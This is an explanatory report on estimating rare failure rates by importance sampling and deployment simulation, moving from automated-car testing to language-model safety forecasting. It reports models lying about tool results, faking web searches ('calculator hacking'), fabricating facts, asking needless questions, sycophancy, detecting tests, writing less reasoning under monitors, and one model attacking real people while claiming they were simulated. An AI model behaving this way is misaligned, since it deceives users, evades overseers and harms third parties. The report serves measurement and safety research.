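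The edge of the rectangles is jagged, and every corner can require its own bell curve. To need fewer curves, the researchers train a neural network to separate crashes from safe runs, then shift its threshold until everything it classes as safe lies inside the rectangles. They tested this in a one-minute simulation of an automated car following a human driver, who changes acceleration at random every four seconds. The network cut the number of bell curves from 5,644 to 42. Plain sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. The single-curve cross-entropy method and splitting gave estimates that looked stable but were probably too low, since they fell below those from better proposals.

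The guarantee depends on the monotonicity condition, and Arief and colleagues say their car-following test only comes close to meeting it. The van past the bend violates the condition, because the vehicle crashes there but survives 95% of dangerous cut-ins, which look more extreme. Driving software trained on data can fail in mild situations for reasons nobody anticipated. The method also assumes that the random inputs follow normal distributions, though the researchers suggest that mixtures of normal distributions could approximate others. Even when all the conditions hold, the bound applies only to the crash rate under the exposure model that the tester supplied.

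### The rarest traffic has the fewest records

The weights can also be wrong. The situations that cause most crashes are usually the rarest in the records. If the natural probability $p$ is ten times too small for those situations, the estimated rate is about ten times too low, and the interval around it is as narrow as before.

Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, measured how limited data about the inputs affects an estimate of a rare event's probability. Their event was the sum of several independent random quantities exceeding a high threshold, and the tester knows each quantity's distribution only from a limited number of records. The effect depends on the tail of the distribution, which describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. With a light tail, such as a bell curve's, the sum usually gets large because many of the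 quantities are somewhat above average. With a heavy tail, such as a Pareto distribution's, it usually gets large because one quantity takes an extreme value, so the tester needs to know how common extreme values are, and she may have no record of any.

For a sum of ten quantities, where the true probability was about 1 in 100,000, they drew 100 fresh sets of records and computed the probability from each set as though it were the whole distribution. The table describes the middle half of the 100 estimates.

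| Number of records | Light tails | Heavy tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Spread around the true value | Far too low |
| 100,000 | Within about 50% of the true value | Too low |
| 1 million | Mostly within about 20% | About as good as light tails with 1,000 records |

In a harder case, with 100 quantities and a probability of 1 in 10 million, 100 million records weren't enough for the heavier tails. More than three quarters of the estimates were almost 100% below the true value.

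A common way to measure this uncertainty is the bootstrap, which draws new datasets at random from the existing records and recalculates the estimate for each. Huang and colleagues found that for heavy tails the bootstrap vastly understates the uncertainty, even when the number of records approaches one divided by the probability being estimated. A redrawn dataset can't contain a value more extreme than any in the original. Extending the tail with a standard formula for extreme values helped somewhat but introduced a bias. They conclude that the safest remedy is to collect far more records than one divided by the probability, and that estimating how heavy the tail is can show when this is necessary.

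Driving data can have heavy tails. In the lane-change study, the reciprocal of the gap followed a Pareto distribution. Suppose a tester knows that one cut-in in 1,000 has a gap under 10 metres and wants to estimate how many have a gap under 5. If she fits an exponential curve to the reciprocal of the gap, she gets one in a million. If she fits a Pareto curve with an exponent of 3, she gets one in 8,000, or 125 times as many. With 10,000 recorded cut-ins, she would probably find none under 5 metres if the exponential curve were right, but she would also have a 29% chance of finding none if the Pareto curve were right. With 174,000 records, about the number the lane-change study used, she could easily tell the curves apart at 5 metres, but she would face the same uncertainty at 2.5 metres.

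She could avoid curves and count how many records fall in each cell, as Feng and colleagues did with their 414,770 cut-ins. But a kind of cut-in that occurs once in a million has a 66% chance of not appearing in that many records. If it doesn't appear, its estimated natural probability is zero, and so is the weight of any crash it causes.

Severe events are much rarer than cut-ins. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes a naturalistic study in which about 3,500 Americans drove 34.5 million miles and had about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes. The data include more than 2.1 million ordinary turns at intersections, but the reported shares work out to only about 390 crashes and 890 near-crashes for such turns. Police files cover far more crashes, including around 32,000 fatal ones a year, but lack the vehicles' speeds and paths over time, which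 testers need to calculate how likely a sequence of movements was.

### A traffic model matched to crash records

Researchers can use crash records to correct the tail of a traffic model. *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) did this for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded the position of every vehicle 2.5 times a second. A neural network of the type used in language models learned from these recordings to predict a probability distribution over how all the vehicles would move next, and the simulator draws from that distribution.

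The network reproduced ordinary driving well but couldn't learn how often crashes happen, because its training data contained so few. The researchers therefore made the simulator allow a predicted crash only with a certain probability, and otherwise use a second network to push the vehicles apart. Without that second network, the error in the simulated crash rate was several orders of magnitude larger, so a traffic model can get speeds and distances right and still be very wrong about crashes.

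The researchers set the filter in two steps. First, they used one acceptance probability for all predicted crashes and adjusted it until the simulated crash rate matched the recorded one. Then they gave each type of crash its own probability. For example, if rear-end collisions made up 60% of simulated crashes but 30% of recorded ones, they would halve their acceptance probability. The final simulation had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in the record.

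Other comparisons are more informative than this match, because the researchers didn't tune the filter to them. The simulated crashes were about as severe as those in police reports from 2016 to 2020. The simulation also reproduced how often vehicles come within 10 metres of each other, and how much time passes between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. These near-miss statistics matter more for testing an automated vehicle than the human crash rate does. The crash rate reflects only the situations that people fail to escape, but the vehicle will also face those that people do escape, and it may crash in some of them.

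The evidence comes from one roundabout. Yan and colleagues also modelled a German one, but checked the model only on ordinary driving there. To cover a whole city, testers would need recordings and crash records from every complicated junction, or would have to assume that results from one junction hold at others.

### What the simulator leaves out

Even with a perfect traffic model, the vehicle in the simulator may differ from the one on the road. Liu and colleagues bypassed object recognition when they tested Autoware. They attribute the gap between simulation and reality mainly to unrealistic sensor data and unrealistic human behaviour in the simulator.

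In the cut-in example, suppose the vehicle's cameras miss the other car in one of every 100 dangerous cut-ins. The crash rate rises only from 5 to about 6 per million, because these cut-ins are rare and already dangerous. But if the cameras miss a stopped car in one of every 100,000 ordinary encounters, the rate rises to 15 per million. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A proposal concentrated on other drivers' worst manoeuvres produces few tests of such crashes, so it might miss most of them even if the simulator included cameras.

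Smaller choices also change the estimate. *TeraSim* (2025), a paper on the simulator that Liu and colleagues used, gives Autoware's crash rate as 4.16 per 1,000 miles, while Liu and colleagues report 3.01. Both papers report 936 hours of computation, but *TeraSim* counts about 6,000 laps and Liu and colleagues count about 3,500, possibly because they excluded laps in which the software or the simulator malfunctioned. The benchmark for human drivers also changed, from 1.86 crashes per million miles in *TeraSim* to 3.00 in the other paper. Together, these differences put Autoware's crash rate at about 2,000 times the human rate in *TeraSim* and 1,000 times in the other paper. The difference hardly matters for a vehicle this unsafe, but a factor of two could decide whether a safer vehicle passes.

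Reviewers of Feng and colleagues' 2021 highway study had a main concern about the gap between simulation and real roads. One objected that simulated environments tend to differ strongly from real ones and that the researchers had proved their method unbiased without any real-world experiment. The researchers agreed that all their experiments were simulated, explained that the main difficulty was controlling the surrounding cars on a test track, and left this for future work. Their 2023 study put a real car on a track among simulated ones, which checks the car's real brakes and steering, but a model still determines how the other drivers behave.

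Another reviewer asked for evidence that the method finds the types of crashes that happen on real roads. In reply, the researchers added their comparison of five crash types. They took the types from a national database of fatal crashes, but compared the weighted rates with those in simulated natural traffic, not with those in the database.

The same reviewer worried that a developer could train the next version of its software against the test traffic and suddenly score much better. The researchers answered that the traffic wasn't simply adversarial, because it also took into account how common each manoeuvre is, and that better learning methods could improve it. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because software trained on simulated drivers can learn their particular habits. Its crash rate in the simulator could then fall much further than its crash rate on the road, while the estimate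 remained unbiased for the simulator.

### Drivers who treat an automated car differently

The exposure models in these studies are based on how people drive among other people. Yan and colleagues note that their model may need further work because drivers may behave differently around an automated vehicle. People might cut in more often if they expect the car to brake for them, or follow it too closely because they don't expect it to stop where a human would keep going.

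Suppose dangerous cut-ins are twice as common in front of the automated car as in the records. The true rate is then 10 crashes per million encounters instead of 5, but the 1,665 tests would still produce about 42 crashes, and only their weights would be wrong. Once the tester learns the real frequency, she can double the weight of each crash and get the right rate without running more tests. She can correct most errors in $p$ this way, as long as her proposal covered the situations involved. If the simulated vehicle was wrong, for example because it had no cameras, she has to run the tests again.

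The best source for the corrected frequencies is the record of a fleet already on public roads. Before the first cars are on the road, the tester has to guess how people will behave around them.

### Checking an estimate against a fleet

The most direct check would be to estimate a vehicle's crash rate by importance sampling, put the vehicle on the road, and count its crashes. None of the driving studies described so far did this. Yan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues came closest by comparing simulated human drivers with the crash records of real ones, but both groups had tuned their simulations to those records.

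*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes how the robotaxi company Cruise compared the crash rate over its first million miles with that of ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. The human rate, one crash per 15,414 miles, came from 5.6 million miles driven in leased cars. The paper criticises that estimate, partly because some of its assumptions make human drivers look worse than they are. Cruise's comparison tests whether its fleet is safer than human drivers, but it doesn't test a prediction made from simulation.

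Such a check could also easily go wrong if the two crash rates count different collisions. The human rate in San Francisco, one crash per 15,414 miles, is about 65 per million miles, more than 20 times the Michigan rate that Liu and colleagues used to calibrate their simulated drivers. San Francisco is harder to drive in, but much of the difference probably comes from which collisions each source counts. The San Francisco rate falls to about 12 per million miles if it includes only crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, which the study took to be impacts at 5 miles per hour or more. A simulator that records a crash whenever two outlines overlap would have to apply the same threshold as the fleet's reports before the two rates could be compared.

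A company with a large fleet would have enough miles to check a simulated crash rate against the real one. If its cars crashed once per million miles, 43 million miles would produce about 43 crashes, enough to measure the real rate to within 30%. Waymo's cars had driven more than six times that distance without a driver by the end of June 2026. The simulated estimate would have to cover the same software version, streets and weather as the real miles, and the company would have to record it before counting the crashes, because anyone who knows the real rate can tune a traffic model to match it.

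## Can logs of language model use supply the natural frequencies?

Logs of ordinary chat can supply the natural frequencies, and more directly than traffic records do, because a chatbot's developer stores the exact words that users typed. The developer can take a stored conversation, delete the old model's last reply and have an unreleased model answer the same message. If this is done for a few hundred thousand conversations drawn at random, the share of bad replies estimates the natural rate of failure. The developer can then release the model and check the estimate by counting real failures, which none of the driving studies did. OpenAI has been doing this for its own models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call the method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

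The terms of the driving studies carry over almost one for one.

| Driving | Language models |
|---|---|
| Traffic encounter, such as a cut-in | Conversation prefix: a logged conversation up to and including a user message |
| Mile | Assistant turn: one reply by the model |
| Crash | Graded failure: a reply that a grader labels as a failure |
| Simulated vehicle | The model itself |
| Distribution fitted to recorded traffic | Random sample of logged prefixes |

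The comparison with driving is weakest in how failures are identified. A crash is a physical event, but deciding whether a reply counts as harassment takes judgment. Because there are hundreds of thousands of replies to read, a language model grades them, following written instructions for each kind of failure. Its mistakes matter most when failures are rare. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a model that never fails would seem to fail 10 times per 100,000 replies, which is about the rate OpenAI measured for several real categories. These false alarms would raise both the forecast and the count after release, so the two would agree even though both were too high.

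### Replaying instead of modelling

The driving researchers fitted a distribution $p$ to recorded traffic, partly to calculate weights and partly to simulate drivers who respond to the tested vehicle.

Replaying a recorded cut-in doesn't work well for testing a car, because if the tested vehicle brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the other driver would have acted differently from that moment on. Testing a single reply from a language model doesn't require simulating the user, because the conversation prefix ends with the user's message and the model writes its whole reply before the user does anything else.

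If the tester draws prefixes uniformly from the logs, requests turn up in their natural proportions and every importance weight is 1. She doesn't need the probability of any message, so she doesn't have to estimate a density over text, which would be much harder to get right than a density over gaps and speeds in driving.

But replay is plain sampling, so it doesn't find rare failures any faster. Estimating a failure rate to within 30% still takes about 43 failures. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, produced harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 replies, so a tester would need about 68,000 replies to collect 43 cases. Extremist content appeared in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies, so collecting 43 cases would take about 930,000. For a failure that happens once in 10 million replies, the tester would need 430 million.

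### From a sample of prefixes to a check after release

Williams and colleagues studied the "Thinking" versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Let $X$ be the candidate model and $Y$ the model already in use. The procedure has five steps.

It begins with a uniform sample of user messages from recent conversations with $Y$. For each one, the researchers keep only the conversation through that message. Because they sample messages rather than conversations, a conversation with 40 user messages is 40 times as likely to contribute as a conversation with one. The result is a failure rate per reply, so the risk over a long conversation is higher. At 10 failures per 100,000 replies, about 0.4% of 40-reply conversations would contain a failure if failures were independent.

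$X$ then writes the next reply in a setting as close as possible to the real product, including tools such as a web browser. $Y$ wrote the earlier replies in the prefix, so $X$ continues a conversation it might have handled differently. The researchers also tried simulating several turns, but in preliminary experiments this didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

An automated audit then searches the new replies for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers add any important ones to their list, write the grader's instructions for each kind, and freeze the instructions so that nobody can adjust the grader after release to make the forecast fit the outcome. The forecast is the share of replies that the grader flags, written $r(X \to Y)$ for model $X$ answering prefixes from the time of model $Y$.

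After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with $X$ to get the realised rate $r(X)$. They check whether the audit missed an important kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecasts were to $r(X)$.

The study covered 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows or treats as sensitive, such as hate, help with violent crime, or encouragement of a user's delusions. The other nine concern how the model behaves, such as lying about what a tool returned or claiming to work in the background when it isn't. A GPT-5 Thinking model graded every reply. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

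Much of OpenAI's traffic is missing from this sample. It contains only ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, requests from other companies' software through OpenAI's API, and Codex, its coding agent. They also dropped conversations with attached files, which their software couldn't process. The forecasts and the counts after release both exclude this traffic, so even a perfect match between them would give no information about failures there.

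### Did the rates move as forecast?

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know what will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the "Challenging Prompts" results in OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with each model. The prompts are real ones on which earlier models misbehaved. If a new model does worse on them than its predecessor, it is natural to guess that it will also do worse in use.

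The comparison covers nine categories of disallowed content over three successive model changes. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The simulation gave the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, the simulation gave the right direction in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. When the researchers included the categories for which no hard prompts exist, the simulation gave the right direction in 84% of the cases with a change of 1.5 or more.

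There are only thirteen cases, and three of the six misses for the hard prompts came from extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the hard extremism prompts, so all three comparisons were ties, which counted as wrong. The simulation was right all three times, but the forecast rates differed by only about 0.5 per 100,000, or roughly one reply in a sample of 200,000. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller gap than in the overall percentages.

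Across all 20 categories and three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that probably comes from differences between categories. GPT-5.4 stated facts that its own chain of thought treated as untrue in 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in 4.6, and a forecast that only gets this order right will correlate well. The typical error is more informative, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The paper also puts the method's lower limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages.

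### No better overall than assuming nothing changes

Any developer can use the previous model's real failure rate as a forecast for the next model, without simulation. The table compares this forecast with the simulated one for six of the 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
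| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the top three rows, the forecast predicted a large change almost exactly. In the bottom three, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate. Across all 20 categories, the rates that Williams and colleagues list give a median error of about 1.5 for both methods.

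Before they looked at any real GPT-5.4 conversations, the researchers had publicly registered a statistical test of whether the simulation would beat the previous model's rate. Suppose a forecast gives a failure the probability $p$, and graders then find $K$ failures in $N$ real replies. The forecast's score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big],$$

which is lower the less surprising the real count is under that forecast. The test takes the difference between the two methods' scores in each category and averages it. Then it flips the signs of those differences in every possible combination, and counts how often the average would favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real one did. The answer was 66% of the time ($p = 0.66$), so the test gives no support to the claim that simulation is more accurate overall.

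Common failures dominate this score. The simulation's large win on lying about tools nearly cancelled its large loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference. Because so few categories determine the result, the score is weak evidence in either direction.

A second registered test compared the simulation with the hard prompts on the nine categories they cover. The researchers converted the share of unsafe answers to hard prompts into a rate per 100,000 ordinary replies by fitting a line for each category through the three earlier models. The simulation came closer in six of the nine categories, with $p = 0.047$. But while analysing the results, the researchers found a mistake in how they had calculated the hard-prompt estimates and a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They corrected both after seeing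 the outcomes, and the p-values changed considerably in the process. They state that the second result should not count as confirmatory.

| Version of the forecasts | Against the previous model's rate | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release, before the team saw real outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

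Both corrections weakened the case for the researchers' method, which is some reason to trust their account. But the only forecasts they made before release did not convincingly beat either baseline. The April forecasts came from a more realistic version of the simulation, which they built after GPT-5.4 was already in use but before they looked at the data they would check it against.

The simulation did better where behaviour changed more. Its estimate was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues suggest that the simulation has a roughly constant bias, which matters more when the real rate changes little. A developer learns which categories changed only after release, so she can't choose the better method for each one in advance.

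### A failure nobody had listed

Calculator hacking is also the only new kind of misbehaviour that appeared in ChatGPT during the months of the study. The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a web search. This behaviour arrived with GPT-5.1, and the researchers detected it when they later ran their automated audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 release. An engineer who writes test prompts for known failures would have had no reason to test for it. But the behaviour was fairly common, and one retrospective success can't show how often the audit would miss a failure.

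For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, zero cases in 700,000 would normally limit the rate to about 4 per million. The researchers set a higher limit of about 29 per million for each new kind, because they allow for up to ten unknown kinds and assume that the audit reliably notices a kind only if it appears at least ten times.

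### Is the error in the prefixes or in the replay?

For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate of calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Two things could have gone wrong. Users may have asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or the replayed GPT-5.4 may have worked under different conditions from the real one. After release, the researchers could separate these, because they could also replay GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations:

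$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{replay environment}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{prefixes}}$$

The numerator and denominator of the environment term use the same model and mix of conversations, so any difference between them must come from how the replay runs. In the prefix term, only the source of the conversations differs. The two errors can be in opposite directions and partly cancel.

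The largest errors came mostly from the environment. Without the environment's errors, the worst forecast for any category would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software that serves real users. They have since changed the software they use. Tools are a harder problem, because the web pages or files a model would have seen in real use may have changed or disappeared.

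In driving, the modelled traffic is a major source of doubt, whereas logs of language model use record real users. The weak point with logs is whether the tested system is the one people will use. This favours the method, since engineers can fix a mismatched environment but can't make next month's users behave like last month's.

Before releasing a new model, a developer can measure the environment error for the old one by replaying it on its own conversations and comparing the result with its real rate. Correcting the new model's forecast by the same factor is unreliable, because the bias can change between models. The correction would have helped for harassment, where GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 and its real rate was 56.0. Scaling GPT-5.4's forecast in the same proportion raises it from 36.5 to 54, much nearer the real 63.4. But for non-violent wrongdoing, the same method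 would have moved the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, when the real rate was 11.4. The simulation is better at predicting whether a rate will rise or fall than at predicting the rate itself, possibly because a bias that affects both models' simulated rates alike cancels when they are compared.

The prefix errors were smaller but not negligible. In the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from that model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's adjustments, such as changes to the model's standing instructions. The week-to-week variation suggests that the most recent weeks of logs supply better prefixes than the long average the researchers used.

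### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A test measures the natural rate only if the system behaves in the test as it does in use. A car's brakes work the same on a test track as on the road, but a language model may detect from a prompt that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2026 that this awareness had already affected the results of behavioural tests.

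Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each complete conversation was real use or a test. They had another model read GPT-5.2's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. They also looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone is overseeing or judging the model.

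| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classes the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Chain of thought mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.84–76% |

The traditional tests ranged from competition mathematics and coding tasks to scenarios designed to elicit deception. The detector mostly relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

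Replay therefore removes the most obvious cues. But an average of 5% gives little information about the few conversations in which a serious failure is possible. One commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* asked whether the situations that make a model suspicious are also the ones that matter for safety. Another replied that models often become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in both real and simulated use. According to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures also often trigger misaligned behaviour. If the same events trigger both suspicion and failure, suspicion could be rare overall but common among failures.

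### Models that suspect tests more often

GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and newer models think about tests far more. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than it had expected. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the findings, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), is the technical report. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). According to the same report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought that evaluators were reading it.

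The same news report mentions an OpenAI finding that agents write noticeably less reasoning once told that a monitor is watching. This affects the graders as well as the tests, because OpenAI's scheme counts a reply as a fabricated fact only if the chain of thought indicates that the claim is untrue. A model that fabricated just as often but wrote less reasoning would have a lower measured rate of fabrication, both in the simulation and in the count after release.

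A model can think about being tested without acting differently because of it. Anthropic tries to measure when such thoughts affect a model's actions, with tools that use its internal activity as well as its text. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three of Anthropic's earlier models. cheema criticises the company for not estimating how these choices changed the model's behaviour, or even whether they made it look better or worse.

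OpenAI found that tests overstated the natural rate of failure in one setting, although a model that suspects a test might be expected to behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent on a long task runs into a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the stated purpose was right and worsened them if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

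A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also serve as an excuse for harmful behaviour. During one of the UK institute's security tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, against uninvolved real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

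Suspicion can raise or lower a measured failure rate, so a tester can't correct for it with a fixed factor. She can check for it in each new candidate by running the detector on the candidate's replayed conversations, then on its real ones after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, still lists deployment simulation among the company's methods, but the close match between real and simulated traffic in the table above covers only GPT-5.2.

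## How are language model failures too rare for a log sample estimated?

A developer who replays logged conversations sees only the failures in the replies she generates. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of catching it is only about 10%. A service that answers a billion messages a day would produce that failure about 100 times a day.

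Such failures can be rare for two different reasons. A language model picks each token at random according to probabilities it has just computed, so it can answer the same prompt safely a thousand times and then answer it badly. Let $Q(c)$ be the chance that the model fails when it answers the conversation prefix $c$. The natural rate is the average of this chance over real use, and $m$ prefixes drawn at random from the logs approximate it:

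$$r = E_{c\sim p}[Q(c)] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} Q(c_i)$$

A rate of one in a million could mean that every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad reply. It could also mean that one prompt in a million gets a bad reply every time. If the tester generates $k$ replies to each of $m$ prompts, the variance of her estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{1}{m}\left(\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \frac{E[Q(1-Q)]}{k}\right).$$

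Drawing more replies per prompt shrinks only the second term, so the tester needs more prompts to shrink the first. The table shows three ways a natural rate of one in a million can arise. In each case, estimating the rate to within 30% takes about 43 million replies with one reply per prompt. The last column shows how many prompts the tester would need if she knew $Q$ exactly for every prompt she drew.

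| Source of the failures | Prompts needed if $Q$ is known |
|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1 time in a million | 1 |
| 1 prompt in 1,000 fails 1 time in 1,000 | 43,000 |
| 1 prompt in a million fails every time | 43 million |

Better sampling of replies therefore solves the first case completely, helps a lot in the second and does nothing in the third.

### Rare replies to a known prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without trying to get around the models' safety training. A trained grader scored each reply. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it chose tokens at random in the usual way and replied to each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one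 harmful reply to 74% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

With that many tries, even rare mistakes by the grader matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a model that never failed would seem to fail at least once on 63% of the requests. But when the same grader checked another model, Olmo 3 7B, it found harmful replies to only 18% of the requests. Unless the grader wrongly flags Llama's replies far more often, false alarms explain at most a small part of Llama's 74%.

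Generating 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made a less safe version of each model, which is much more likely to comply with a harmful request but otherwise writes like the original. They sampled replies from this altered model $q$ and weighted each harmful reply by $p/q$, where $p$ is the original model. The weight is again a product over steps, which here are the tokens of the reply:

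$$\hat Q(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} I(x_j)\prod_{t}\frac{p(x_{j,t}\mid c,\,x_{j,<t})}{q(x_{j,t}\mid c,\,x_{j,<t})}$$

Here $x_{j,t}$ is token $t$ of reply $j$, and $x_{j,<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Driving researchers had to fit $p$ to recorded traffic, but in this case $p$ is the model under test. The model computes these probabilities as it generates text, so the numerator is exact.

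Suppose the original model begins to comply with a request once in 10,000 tries, the altered model does so half the time, and the two write identically after that. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, each with a weight of $0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002$, and the estimate is $250 \times 0.0002 / 500$, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, the tester would have a 5% chance of seeing any harmful ones.

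With real models, the altered and original versions differ a little at every token, and over hundreds of tokens the weights can become as unstable as in a long drive. Angell and colleagues limit this in two ways. They mix some of the original model's probabilities into each token the altered model writes, and after a set number of tokens they let the original model finish the reply, so that every later token multiplies the weight by exactly 1. The mixing protects less than a defensive mixture over whole replies would. If half of the probability at each token comes from the original model, no token can multiply the weight by more than 2, but ten tokens can still multiply it by 1,024. The researchers chose the settings by running a version of the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests, then used those settings for all requests.

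These estimates matched those from 10,000 plain replies while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reduction was larger for rarer failures. In tests on 20 harmless but leading prompts per trait, it was larger for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) than for made-up facts, which were more common.

The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, though. If a request has a failure chance of 1 in 10,000, its 10,000 plain replies contain one failure on average. The researchers also left out requests whose plain replies contained no failures. A request with a true failure chance of 1 in 100,000 therefore enters the comparison only about 10% of the time, and its plain estimate is then at least ten times too high. For one request to Phi-4, the weighted estimate was 5 in a trillion, which no feasible plain sample could check.

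The experiments also don't cover the way people increasingly use these models. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that answer without a written chain of thought. They describe how to extend the formula to reasoning and to conversations of several turns, but a long chain of thought adds many factors to the importance weight, and the conversations require a simulated user. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but most outside testers don't.

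### Sampling from the original model only

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues at Tulane University, 2026) adapts a method from physics simulations that resembles multilevel splitting. The original model, rather than an altered one, writes many replies in parallel and pauses every few tokens. At each pause, a program groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies replies in the likelier groups and drops some in the others.

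Suppose the model starts 1,000 replies, each with a weight of 0.001. At the first pause, 990 look like refusals and 10 look like the start of compliance. The program continues with 500 of the refusals and 500 copies of the other 10. The refusals still have a total weight of 0.99, or 0.00198 each, and the copies have a total weight of 0.01, or 0.00002 each. If 5 of the copies end in a harmful answer and none of the refusals do, the estimated rate of harmful answers is $5 \times 0.00002$, or 1 in 10,000.

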